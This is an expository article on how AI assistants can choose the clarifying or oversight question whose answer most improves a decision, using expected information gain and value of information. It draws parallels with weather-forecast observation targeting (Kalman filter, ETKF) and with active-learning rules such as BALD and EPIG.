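# Teaching AI systems to identify which human input would most reduce their uncertainty

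## The problem of choosing what to ask, and how its value is measured

AI systems that act for people usually start from incomplete instructions. They can ask for what is missing, but people have limited time and patience, and many possible questions would make little difference to the result. Other fields faced this problem earlier. Statisticians and decision theorists developed the standard measures of a question's value between 1956 and 1966, and since the 1990s weather forecasters have used related methods to decide where to take a few extra measurements.

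*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the request "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the preferred departure time and any limit on layovers. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can guess these details, perhaps from earlier trips. It can ask a clarifying question, which checks what the traveller wants before the assistant acts. Or it can send an oversight request, which asks a responsible person to approve, correct or take over a decision. If every sensible fare exceeds the employer's limit, for example, the request might go to a travel manager. A query is any request for human input, including clarifying questions, oversight requests, and requests to label an example or compare two options.

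*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the available information does not settle which of several courses of action the user wants. Ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the language itself. In a travel request, "London" is ambiguous because Ontario also has a London, though the traveller's calendar may settle which city is meant. If the request does not say how many layovers are acceptable, it is underspecified, and reading it more closely would not fill the gap.

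An assistant booking a work trip has to choose whether to ask a question, what to ask and whom to ask. Whether to ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble the question would cause. If it asks, it should choose the question whose answer would improve the booking most, and put it to someone who knows the answer or has the authority to give it. The traveller knows which seat they prefer, a client may know when the meeting starts, and only the manager can waive the fare limit.

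### Beliefs and bits

Suppose the assistant is unsure about two details. Past trips suggest that the traveller is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, and a wrong guess causes 1 unit of inconvenience. The travel date is probably Thursday (90%) but might be Friday (10%), and a wrong guess causes 100 units because the traveller misses the meeting.

These probabilities are the assistant's prior belief, the one it holds before an answer. The belief it holds afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

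$$b_y(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,q)}{p(y\mid q)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown detail, $b(\theta)$ the prior probability of each possibility, $q$ the question and $y$ the answer. Each possibility gains or loses probability according to how likely it made the answer. The term $p(y\mid\theta,q)$ is the answer model, the system's assumption about how a person's answers depend on what they want or know.

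Entropy puts a number on how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The seat preference is as uncertain as the coin toss, so it also has 1 bit. The date has 0.47 bits because the assistant already has a good idea of it.

Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy that an answer should bring:

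$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y\mid q)\,H(b_y)$$

This quantity is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after the answer. If the traveller always answers correctly, no uncertainty is left, so the seat question gains 1 bit and the date question 0.47. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) also gives an equivalent definition, which is how unpredictable the answer is minus how unpredictable it would remain to someone who already knew $\theta$. If the traveller answered by tossing a coin, the answer would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew $\theta$, so the question would gain nothing.

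The statistician D. V. Lindley introduced this measure in 1956, drawing on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A booking assistant has to reach a decision, and the formula for bits has no term for the consequences of a mistake.

### What an answer is worth

Value of information supplies that term. As Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, recount, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer first set out the concept in detail in 1961; Ronald Howard developed it further in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Let $U(\theta,a)$ be how good action $a$ turns out to be if $\theta$ is true. An assistant that acts on belief $b$ can expect at best

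$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

and the value of a question is the expected improvement on that figure:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Before asking a question $q$, the assistant works out the best action it could take after each possible answer, averages the results, and compares that average with the result it expects from acting now. The difference is the value of information, $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$. Subtracting a penalty for asking, $c$, gives the net value, $\mathrm{VoI}(q)-c$, and the question is worth asking only if that is above zero.

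If the assistant doesn't ask, it picks the wrong seat half the time, an expected loss of 0.5, and books the wrong date one time in ten, an expected loss of 10. A correct answer to either question removes the corresponding loss.

| | Seat | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before asking | 50/50 | 90/10 |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 1 | 100 |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Value of information | 0.5 | 10 |
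| Net value if a question costs 1 | −0.5 | 9 |

The seat question ranks first by bits, but the date question is worth twenty times as much, and at a cost of 1 per question it is the only one worth asking. A common shortcut, asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, fails in the same way as ranking by bits. With the threshold at 85%, the assistant would ask about the seat and book Thursday without checking the date. Dong and colleagues criticise thresholds for this reason. They compared guessing an animal, where a correct guess earned 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10, and deducted 0.05 per question in both. In the diagnosis case they show, the agent that computed value of information kept asking for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

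Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information has value only when it could change what the system does. For example, suppose the traveller names the wrong day one time in twenty, whichever day is right. The assistant does best to follow the answer, which reduces its expected loss from 10 to 5, so the question is worth 5. If the error rate is one in ten instead, hearing "Friday" raises the assistant's belief that Friday is right from 10% to exactly 50%, which gives it no reason to switch. The question still yields 0.21 bits of information on average, but its value is zero.

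The general rule for such cases in *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, is to ask when the chance of error without asking exceeds the loss from asking, as a fraction of the loss from a mistake, plus the error rate of the answer. For the date, that means asking when 0.10 exceeds 0.01 plus the traveller's error rate. The rule assumes that the person errs equally often in both directions, and the proof contains no evidence of how accurate real people's answers are.

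Any error in the beliefs used to calculate these figures carries over into the figures. Rainforth and colleagues consider this hard to avoid, because the calculation concerns data that nobody has gathered yet, and they recommend simpler rules of thumb when no accurate model is available. The dependence is even greater with a language model. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to state its own probabilities, predict how a user would reply to each multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, and restate its probabilities after each imagined reply. On a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should not do worse than asking nothing on average, because it allows only questions whose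 expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The most likely cause is error in the model's probabilities, which matched its actual accuracy less well on diseases than on animals.

### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits the single number $c$ into the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task while it waits. The agent can also search for the answer itself, but this takes computing time, and each failed search makes it less likely that the record exists and that another search will succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some old booking shows the seat preference, and each search finds such a record half the time if it exists. By the paper's formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second has 21% if the first fails, and the third has 14% if both fail. As the chance of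 success falls, asking eventually becomes a better choice than searching again.

Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. In this setting, an agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide whether it should ask. In one example, two coding agents need the same developer at once. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Which question should go first depends on everything else in the queue, and they prove that no ranking based on scoring each agent separately is always optimal. An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking early, since the answer may arrive while it is busy.

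Researchers have theorised about the cost term far more than they have measured it. Dong and colleagues use a fixed cost per question and call a realistic model of mental effort an open research challenge. They also note that their formula omits a privacy cost, since a question about symptoms or preferences may draw out information that the person would rather keep private. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed from the instructions, recommends asking only when the value of information exceeds the cost of interruption, but does not quantify that cost. The cost probably varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments on office interruptions, in which the same interruption did more or less harm depending on when it came.

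### Doubts that a person can and cannot settle

Suppose a strike may ground Friday's flights, and neither the assistant nor the traveller knows whether it will happen. The traveller's answer would be the same, or equally random, whether or not the strike is coming. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's posterior then equals its prior, so the question has no expected information gain and no value, however high the entropy of that prior. The airline might know more. The traveller can still say whether a refundable ticket is worth the extra fare, and that may be all the assistant needs.

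Statisticians have long made a similar distinction between *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which nothing can. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction breaks down in conversation. Uncertainty about a missing travel date is irreducible for a system that must answer at once, but reducible for one that may ask a follow-up question. It becomes irreducible again if the person doesn't know the date. They also cite tests in which numerical estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system with only those scores could hardly tell which of its uncertainties a person might remove.

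Directly measuring the part of the uncertainty that a clarification would remove looks more promising. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines this part as the entropy of the system's output given the request, minus the average entropy once a clarification is added. Researchers can estimate it by varying the clarifications while holding the model fixed, and can examine uncertainty about the model itself by varying the model while holding the clarifications fixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the model reports one score for its confidence in the next action and another for its doubt that the request is complete. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be uncertain because the shop has many similar shirts, in which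 case it should proceed with care, or because the request doesn't give a size, in which case it should ask.

A traveller who has never thought about layovers may have no settled preference to report, and the question itself may help form one. The formulas leave out this case because they treat $\theta$ as fixed while the question is asked, an assumption that matters a great deal when manipulation is possible.

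### The same choice in weather forecasting

A computer weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. This estimate is always imperfect, particularly over oceans, where instruments are sparse, and small errors in it grow as the forecast runs. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and use the spread among them to judge how uncertain they should be. Before an important forecast, they can send an aircraft to release dropsondes, instrument packages that measure the air as they fall. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *adaptive observations* describes such targeted observations as data obtained specifically to improve the starting conditions for a chosen forecast, and names ensembles as one guide to where to take them. Data assimilation then combines a forecast with the new measurements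 to update the estimate of the atmosphere, playing the same role as Bayes' rule does with a traveller's answer. The stakes are represented by the verification region, the area and time for which the forecast is meant to improve. If that is the Californian coast in two days' time, modest uncertainty about a storm now over the Pacific can justify a flight, while much greater uncertainty over Siberia may not.

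## How weather forecasters estimate an observation's worth in advance

Forecasters began planning observations to improve a particular forecast in the mid-1990s. Thorpe's *Predictability and Targeted Observations* traces the idea to an October 1994 meeting of the US Weather Research Program. The meeting's report suggested sending drones and dropsondes to the places where errors would most harm a forecast. Flights have to be arranged in advance, so forecasters must choose where to observe before they know what the weather there will be.

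Forecasters in the US Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme, which began flights over the Pacific in 1999, first pick a threatening event and draw a verification region around the place it may hit. They run an ensemble of forecasts from the present, through the time when an aircraft could take measurements, to the time of the event. Next they list the feasible observations, which in 2001 were a set of flight tracks designed in advance. They predict how much each option would reduce the forecast error in the verification region, and choose the one with the largest predicted reduction. Majumdar, Bishop and colleagues report in *Can We Predict the Reduction in Forecast Error Variance* that the ensemble for the flights of early 2000 had 32 members, which started 24 or 36 hours before the aircraft's measurements. The forecasts to be improved ran one to three days beyond those measurements.

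The difficult step is predicting the effect of a measurement that nobody has taken yet. Berliner, Lu and Snyder (1999), in *Statistical design for adaptive weather observations*, treated this as a problem in statistical design, the branch of statistics that plans experiments before any data exist. Their formulation explicitly includes the uncertainty of the current estimate, the growth of errors, the form and accuracy of the observations, and the data assimilation. It also shows that the best site depends on what one chooses to minimise, such as the total error variance of a particular forecast.

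### The covariance formula

Forecasters call their estimate of the atmosphere before a new measurement the background, and their estimate after it the analysis. A covariance matrix describes the likely errors in each. Its diagonal contains the error variance (the average squared error) of every quantity at every location. The other entries are covariances, which are positive where two errors tend to have the same sign and zero where they are uncorrelated.

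Hamill and Snyder (2002), in *Using Improved Background-Error Covariances from an Ensemble Kalman Filter for Adaptive Observations*, predict the effect of a measurement with the update rule of the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an uncertain estimate with noisy data:

$$P^a = P^b - P^b H^\top (H P^b H^\top + R)^{-1} H P^b$$

- $P^b$ and $P^a$ are the error covariance matrices of the background and the analysis.
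- $H$ converts a state of the atmosphere into the readings that the instruments would give. For one thermometer at one grid point, it is a row of zeros with a single 1.
- $R$ is the covariance matrix of the instruments' own errors.
- $\top$ marks a transpose and $-1$ an inverse.

Moving the aircraft changes $H$ but not $P^b$, so forecasters can compare sites by trying the $H$ for each one. Because $P^b$ describes the uncertainty that remains after the routine network has reported, they count only the further reduction a flight would bring.

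For a single quantity with error variance $v$ and an instrument with error variance $r$, the subtracted term is $v^2/(v+r)$. A perfect instrument removes all of $v$, and a very poor one removes almost nothing. If the errors at two sites covary, a reading at one site helps correct both.

The measured value does not appear in the formula. To see why, write the analysis as

$$x^a = x^b + K(y - Hx^b), \qquad K = P^b H^\top (H P^b H^\top + R)^{-1}$$

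where $x^b$ is the background, $y$ the reading and $K$ the weight that the reading receives. If $x^t$ is the true state and $\varepsilon$ the instrument's error, then $y = Hx^t + \varepsilon$, and the error that remains is

$$x^t - x^a = (I-KH)(x^t - x^b) - K\varepsilon$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A surprising reading moves the estimate further than an expected one, but the typical size of the remaining error depends only on the variances of the background and the instrument, which forecasters estimate beforehand. They can therefore work out the benefit of a flight before the plane takes off. Questions to people often lack this convenience: the booking assistant's remaining doubt about the date depends on which day the traveller names, so it has to average over the possible answers.

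Hamill and Snyder score each site by the trace of $P^b - P^a$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is the total variance that a measurement there should remove, and they choose the site where it is largest. This rule improves the estimate of the whole atmosphere at the time of the measurement, which suits a weather service that will use that estimate to issue forecasts of many lengths.

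When one forecast matters more than the rest, the score needs a further factor. Let $M$ be a linear approximation to the forecast model, a matrix that converts a small error now into the error it will become. The forecast variance that the measurement removes is then roughly

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[M(P^b - P^a)M^\top\right]$$

In *Quantifying the Impact of Observations Using Ensembles*, Etherton and Bishop add another matrix that selects the verification region, so that improvements elsewhere don't count.

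Storing $P^b$ in full would be impractical. The simplified atmosphere in which Hamill and Snyder tested their method has 67,080 grid points, so a covariance matrix for just one variable would have 4.5 billion entries. They estimate it from an ensemble of $n = 100$ forecasts instead:

$$P^b \approx \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is one member and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all members. The variance is large where the members disagree. The covariance between two sites is positive if the members that are warmer than average at one site are also warmer than average at the other.

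### Two sites and one forecast

Suppose a forecast for the Californian coast equals $x_A + 3x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the conditions at two Pacific sites. The errors in the current estimates of these conditions are independent, with variance 4 at A and 1 at B. A dropsonde's measurement error has variance 1, and the aircraft can reach only one site.

Measuring A removes $4^2/(4+1) = 3.2$ from the variance of the current estimate, and measuring B removes $1^2/(1+1) = 0.5$. The aircraft should therefore go to A if the goal is to estimate current conditions. But an error at B triples in the forecast, so its contribution to the variance grows ninefold. Measuring B therefore removes 4.5 from the forecast variance, lowering it from 13 to 8.5, whereas measuring A removes 3.2 and lowers it only to 9.8.

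Now suppose B is better known from the start, with an error variance of 0.25. Measuring it removes only 0.05 from the current variance and 0.45 from the forecast variance. Measuring A reduces both variances more, although the forecast is still three times as sensitive to B as to A.

| Error variance at B | Site measured | Removed from current variance | Removed from forecast variance |
|---|---|---|---|
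| 1 | A | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | A | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Instrument accuracy can also change which site is better to measure. Suppose B's error variance is 1 again, but conditions there raise the dropsonde's error variance to 3. Measuring B then removes $9 \times 1/(1+3) = 2.25$ from the forecast variance, so A is again the better site.

### Uncertainty, growth and measurement error

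According to Bishop, Etherton and Majumdar in *Adaptive Sampling and the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter*, to place an observation well, a forecaster must know how large the error will be at the time of the measurement, how much assimilating the observation will reduce it, and how the remaining error will grow. The main methods differ in how much of this information they use.

The simplest method, ensemble spread, is to send the aircraft where the ensemble members disagree most. It uses only the size of the current error. In the example, it always selects A, which is the wrong choice for the forecast when B's error variance is 1.

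Other methods start from how errors grow. Adjoint sensitivity measures how much one feature of the forecast, such as rainfall in a threatened area, would respond to a small change at each location now. An adjoint model, which traces the effects of small changes backwards through the linearised forecast, computes all the sensitivities in one run, whereas testing each location separately would take an enormous number of forecasts. In the example, the sensitivities are 1 for A and 3 for B, regardless of the error variances.

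Singular vectors are the patterns of small initial error that grow most over a fixed period. In *Targeting observations using singular vectors*, Buizza and Montani (1999) look for patterns that end with the most energy inside the verification area and use them to identify where to take extra observations. In the example, the fastest-growing pattern contains three times as much error at B as at A.

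Hamill and Snyder object that, as forecasters usually apply them, both growth-based methods select the same site regardless of the size of the background error or the accuracy of the instrument. Singular vectors need not have this fault. Growth is the final size of an error divided by its initial size, so it depends on how one measures the initial size. Hansen and Smith (2000), in *The Role of Operational Constraints in Selecting Supplementary Observations*, measure it relative to the error that forecasters expect at each place, because a large uncertainty that grows slightly can do more damage than a tiny one that grows a lot.

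In the example, this means dividing each error by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. The forecast's sensitivity becomes 2 for A and 3 for B in the original case, and 2 for A and 1.5 for B when B is better known, so the singular vector now leans towards the correct site in both cases. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues (1998), in *Singular vectors, metrics, and adaptive observations*, argue that in principle the purpose of the observations determines how to measure initial error. In practice, forecasters have only an estimate of the covariance matrix this requires. The corrected singular vector also doesn't account for the new instrument's accuracy, so in the original case it would still favour B if the dropsonde's error variance there rose to 3.

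Bergot and Doerenbecher (2002), in *A study on the optimization of the deployment of targeted observations*, keep the adjoint and add the missing quantities. For a single measurement at site $i$, they predict that the variance of the chosen forecast feature will fall by

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k a_{ik}\,g_k\right)^2}{\sigma_o^2 + a_{ii}}$$

where $g_k$ is the sensitivity of the forecast to location $k$, $a_{ik}$ the covariance between the errors at $i$ and $k$, and $\sigma_o^2$ the instrument's error variance. For B in the original example, this is $(1\times3)^2/(1+1) = 4.5$, as before.

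Their formula also shows when a simpler method is good enough. If the instrument is accurate and the errors are nearly independent, with about the same variance everywhere, the best site is the one with the greatest sensitivity. If the sensitivity hardly changes over the distances at which errors are correlated, the best site is the one with the greatest uncertainty. Bergot and Doerenbecher expect real weather to require both sensitivity and uncertainty.

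### The ensemble transform Kalman filter

*Adaptive sampling with the ensemble transform Kalman filter Part I* (Bishop, Etherton and Majumdar, 2001) introduced a method that combines uncertainty, error growth and measurement error without an adjoint model. The ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF) estimates error growth from the ensemble. Each member runs through the observation time to the verification time, so it supplies both a value at every candidate site and a forecast for the verification region. If members with higher pressure at B later produce more rain in California, learning the pressure at B will narrow the rain forecast.

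For one site with value $s$ and a forecast quantity $f$, the predicted reduction in forecast variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,f)^2}{\mathrm{var}(s)+r}$$

where $r$ is again the instrument's error variance. In the example, the covariance with the forecast is 4 at A and 3 at B. The formula gives $16/5 = 3.2$ and $9/2 = 4.5$, the same answers as the longer route through $M$.

Forecasters can evaluate every candidate observation site with the same set of ensemble runs. Khare and Anderson (2006), in *An examination of ensemble filter based adaptive observation methodologies*, describe the ETKF as an application of Bayes' rule. They treat the atmosphere's states at the observation and verification times as a single unknown, use the ensemble as a sample from its prior, and condition that prior on an imagined observation. To test another site, forecasters repeat only the conditioning step.

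The "transform" is a shortcut that recombines the existing members so that their spread matches the smaller uncertainty after the observation. Its matrix has one row and column per member, not per grid point, so 32 members need only a 32-by-32 matrix. Majumdar, Bishop and colleagues (2002), in *Adaptive sampling with the ensemble transform Kalman filter. Part II*, describe the filter as an order of magnitude faster than the technique it replaced.

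Hamill and Snyder's method and the ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF) would give equivalent results if both started from the same ensemble after the routine observations. Hamill and Snyder's method passes those observations through the actual assimilation scheme, which is more accurate but takes more computation than the ETKF's approach of estimating their effect from the ensemble.

### Signal variance

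After a flight, forecasters can run the forecast with and without the new data. The difference between the two results is called the signal. *Introduction to signal variance*, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), includes a map for a flight on 11 February 2000 in which the squared signal at the time of the measurements is largest near where the dropsondes fell. Signal variance is the average squared signal expected over many such occasions, and the ETKF predicts it before the flight.

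Under the right conditions, signal variance equals the reduction in forecast error variance. For a measurement at B in the original example, the gap between the reading and the background has a variance of 2, with 1 from the background and 1 from the instrument. The assimilation gives the reading a weight of one half, so the correction to the estimate at B has a variance of $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$. The forecast multiplies this variance by nine, giving a signal variance of 4.5, which matches the reduction found earlier. They match because, with correct weights, the correction is uncorrelated with the error that remains, so their variances in the forecast add up to the original forecast error variance: $4.5 + 8.5 = 13$.

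The conditions, according to Majumdar and colleagues, are that errors grow linearly and that the ETKF's covariances are accurate and match those in the assimilation system. A mismatch can make the forecast worse. Suppose B's true error variance is 0.25 but the assimilation system assumes 4. It then gives the reading a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.2, which raises the error variance at B from 0.25 to 0.65. The signal variance in the forecast is large, at 7.2, even though the forecast's error variance has risen by 3.6. A large signal shows only that the data changed the forecast, not that they improved it.

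Hamill and Snyder give a version of the covariance formula for a system with imperfect weights $\hat{K}$:

$$P^a = (I-\hat{K}H)\,P^b\,(I-\hat{K}H)^\top + \hat{K}R\hat{K}^\top$$

It requires the true $P^b$ as well as the weights that the system will use, so a poor assimilation system changes what an observation is worth. This was a practical problem because, as Etherton and Bishop note, most weather centres at the time assimilated data with error statistics averaged over long periods, although errors near a cold front differ greatly from those in the middle of a high-pressure system. The ETKF's signal variances for the 2000 flights were too large by factors of about 8 at the observation time and 14 at the verification time.

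Even with correct weights, the predicted benefit is an average, and a dropsonde's own errors will sometimes push the estimate further from the truth.

### Choosing several observations

An aircraft can release many dropsondes, and the worth of each depends on where the others fall. We can add a site C to the original example, close to B, with an error that has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the error at B. C's adjoint sensitivity is zero because the forecast doesn't depend on C directly. Measuring C would still remove $(0.9\times3)^2/(1+1) = 3.6$ from the forecast variance, because a reading there also corrects the estimate at B.

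Scored separately, B comes first with 4.5, C second with 3.6 and A last with 3.2. But once the aircraft has measured B, measuring C would remove only another 1.1, while measuring A would still remove 3.2. Measuring B and A therefore removes 7.7 in total, compared with 5.6 for B and C.

Hamill and Snyder handle such overlap with greedy selection. They choose the best single site, update the ensemble as if a measurement there had arrived, and score the remaining sites again. They can do this before the flight because the update doesn't require an actual reading. Choosing 10 sites from 100 this way takes 955 scores, whereas comparing every possible set would take about 17 trillion. The method applies when the errors of successive observations are independent.

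Bergot and Doerenbecher point out that choosing sites one at a time may miss the best combination. Suppose a forecast is the sum of the values at two distant sites, whose errors are independent and each have variance 1, so the forecast's error variance is 2. A third site midway between them also has error variance 1, and its error has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others. If the instruments are perfect, measuring the middle site reduces the forecast's error variance by 1.44, while measuring either outer site reduces it by 1. Choosing one site at a time therefore selects the middle site first, and adding an outer site brings the total reduction to 1.56. Measuring the two outer sites instead would remove all of the variance.

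Etherton and Bishop suggest that an agency could decide whether to fly at all by comparing the predicted improvement with the cost of the flight. To do that, it would have to convert forecast variance into the damage that a better forecast would prevent. The verification region determines whose forecast the flight is meant to improve, but the formula doesn't include any decision that the forecast might change, so its result is not yet a value of information.

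### When the prediction can be trusted

The calculation relies on errors being close to Gaussian (following a bell curve), because otherwise variances and covariances don't describe them well. Suppose half the forecasts in the ensemble take a storm north of a city and half take it south. Their average puts the storm over the city, where none of them has it. The formula also assumes that the uncertainty left after a measurement doesn't depend on the value measured, but here one reading might settle the track almost completely while another leaves it open.

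Errors must also grow nearly linearly, so that doubling an error now would double it later. Hansen and Smith test this by adding a small disturbance to the starting state in one run and subtracting the same disturbance in another. If growth is linear, the two runs depart from the undisturbed forecast by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their statistic $Q$ divides the size of the sum of the two departures by the average size of the departures. It is 0 when the departures cancel exactly, and 1 when the error of the linear approximation is as large as the departures.

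Hansen and Smith used the test to explain why Edward Lorenz and Kerry Emanuel had little success with singular vectors in a simplified model atmosphere. The errors in the starting state were so large that the linear approximation was wrong by well over 100%. The approximation would have been more accurate with smaller starting errors or a shorter forecast.

The ETKF is less exposed to this problem because its members run through the full nonlinear model. But it doesn't rerun the members from their corrected states. It assumes that an observation would shrink the differences between members at the verification time just as it would if those differences grew linearly. Sellwood, Majumdar and Hodyss, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the E.T.K.F. Targeting Method*, warn that this assumption may begin to fail within 24 hours.

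Forecasters need an ensemble whose spread matches the real uncertainty. If every member shares a fault in the weather model, their agreement isn't evidence that the forecast is right. A small ensemble also produces correlations by chance. With 20 members, about one in forty pairs of unrelated quantities will have a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction. A search over hundreds of sites is likely to find several of these chance correlations, and it tends to favour them because it picks the site with the highest score.

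The usual remedy is localization, which multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the two places increases. Targeting complicates this, because weather moves between the time of the observation and the time being forecast. A disturbance over the Pacific today may reach California in two days, and a factor based only on distance would wrongly remove the connection. Khare and Anderson therefore developed a version of the ETKF whose measure of distance accounts for how disturbances travel.

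## Active learning and preference elicitation compared with weather targeting

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label for it to learn from. Usually it starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It fits a model, scores every example in the pool, has a person label the one with the highest score, and refits the model. The pool corresponds to a forecaster's list of possible flight tracks, and active learning methods differ mainly in how they score the examples.

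### Four rules for choosing a label

Suppose a program is learning to predict which travel requests a manager will approve. Once trained, it will handle only business-class flights, but it may ask the manager about any of three requests:

- **A hotel upgrade.** The manager approves about half of these, for reasons that don't appear in the request.
- **A business-class flight.** A strict manager approves 10% of these and a lenient one 90%. The program gives each type of manager a probability of one half.
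- **A helicopter charter.** The manager either always approves these or never does, again with equal probability and regardless of their attitude to flights.

The simplest rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, developed for sorting news stories by topic. The program asks about the example whose label is hardest to predict:

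$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x H[y\mid x,D]$$

Here $x$ is an example, $y$ is its label, $D$ is the set of labels collected so far, and $H$ is the entropy. With two possible labels, the rule selects the example whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. All three requests have a 50% chance of approval, so the rule ranks them equally.

Lewis and Gale used a single model and acknowledged that this underestimates uncertainty. *Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, uses several models. As Lewis and Gale describe it, the algorithm draws two models at random from those that fit the labels so far and requests a label only for examples on which they disagree. Freund and colleagues later proved that the number of queries can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of examples examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if a person had labelled every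 example. The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that a perfect classifier exists.

A committee of models is much like a weather ensemble. But votes conceal how confident each member is. If some members put the hotel upgrade at 51% and others at 49%, the vote splits evenly, though no member has a firm view. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, replace the votes with a measure they call Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD):

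$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[\theta\mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\,H[\theta\mid x,y,D] = H[y\mid x,D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H[y\mid x,\theta]$$

Both forms give the expected information gain about the model's parameters, $\theta$. The second form shows that the score is highest where individual models make confident but conflicting predictions. It is also much easier to compute, because it needs only the current posterior, while the first requires a new posterior for every possible label of every example.

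BALD scores the hotel upgrade at $1-1=0$ bits, the flight at $1-0.47=0.53$ bits and the helicopter charter at $1-0=1$ bit. The program would therefore ask about the helicopter charter, even though it will never have to handle one.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that parameters usually matter only for the predictions they produce. Their measure, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is the average drop in uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of a target $x_*$, drawn at random from the cases the model will have to handle:

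$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\mathbb{E}_y\big[H[y_*\mid x_*,D] - H[y_*\mid x_*,x,y,D]\big]$$

Two decisions by the same manager about business-class flights agree 82% of the time. Seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the next from 1 bit to 0.68, a gain of 0.32. The other two requests don't reduce the uncertainty at all.

| Request | Uncertainty sampling (bits) | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
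|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel upgrade | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Business-class flight | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Helicopter charter | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bickford Smith and colleagues also give an example in which a program has to predict a curve between 0 and 1 but takes its measurements at points ever further away. They prove that its information about the whole curve grows without limit while its information about the part it has to predict shrinks to zero. Large pools make this problem more likely in practice, because they contain more obscure examples for BALD to select.

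### The same rules applied to a flight

If all the errors are Gaussian, these rules give the same formulas the forecasters use. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that in standard Gaussian-process regression, a way of estimating a curve from noisy points, the variance left after an observation doesn't depend on the value observed. The same is true of the forecasters' covariance formula.

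The entropy of a Gaussian quantity depends only on its variance. If a forecast has error variance $\sigma_f^2$, and the ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF) predicts that an observation will remove $\Delta$ of it, the information gained about the forecast is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2-\Delta}$$

This rises with $\Delta$, so EPIG and the ETKF rank sites identically when there is one forecast to improve. In the original example of two Pacific sites, the error variance was 4 at A and 1 at B, the forecast was three times as sensitive to B, and the dropsonde's error variance was 1. The rules give:

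| Rule | Site A | Site B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread (variance) | 4 | 1 | A |
| BALD (bits about current conditions) | 1.16 | 0.50 | A |
| EPIG (bits about the forecast) | 0.20 | 0.31 | B |
| ETKF (forecast variance removed) | 3.2 | 4.5 | B |

Here, uncertainty sampling picks the site with the largest ensemble spread. BALD picks the same site whenever the instrument is equally accurate everywhere, because the term it subtracts is then the same for every site. EPIG and the ETKF pick site B because they take the forecast into account.

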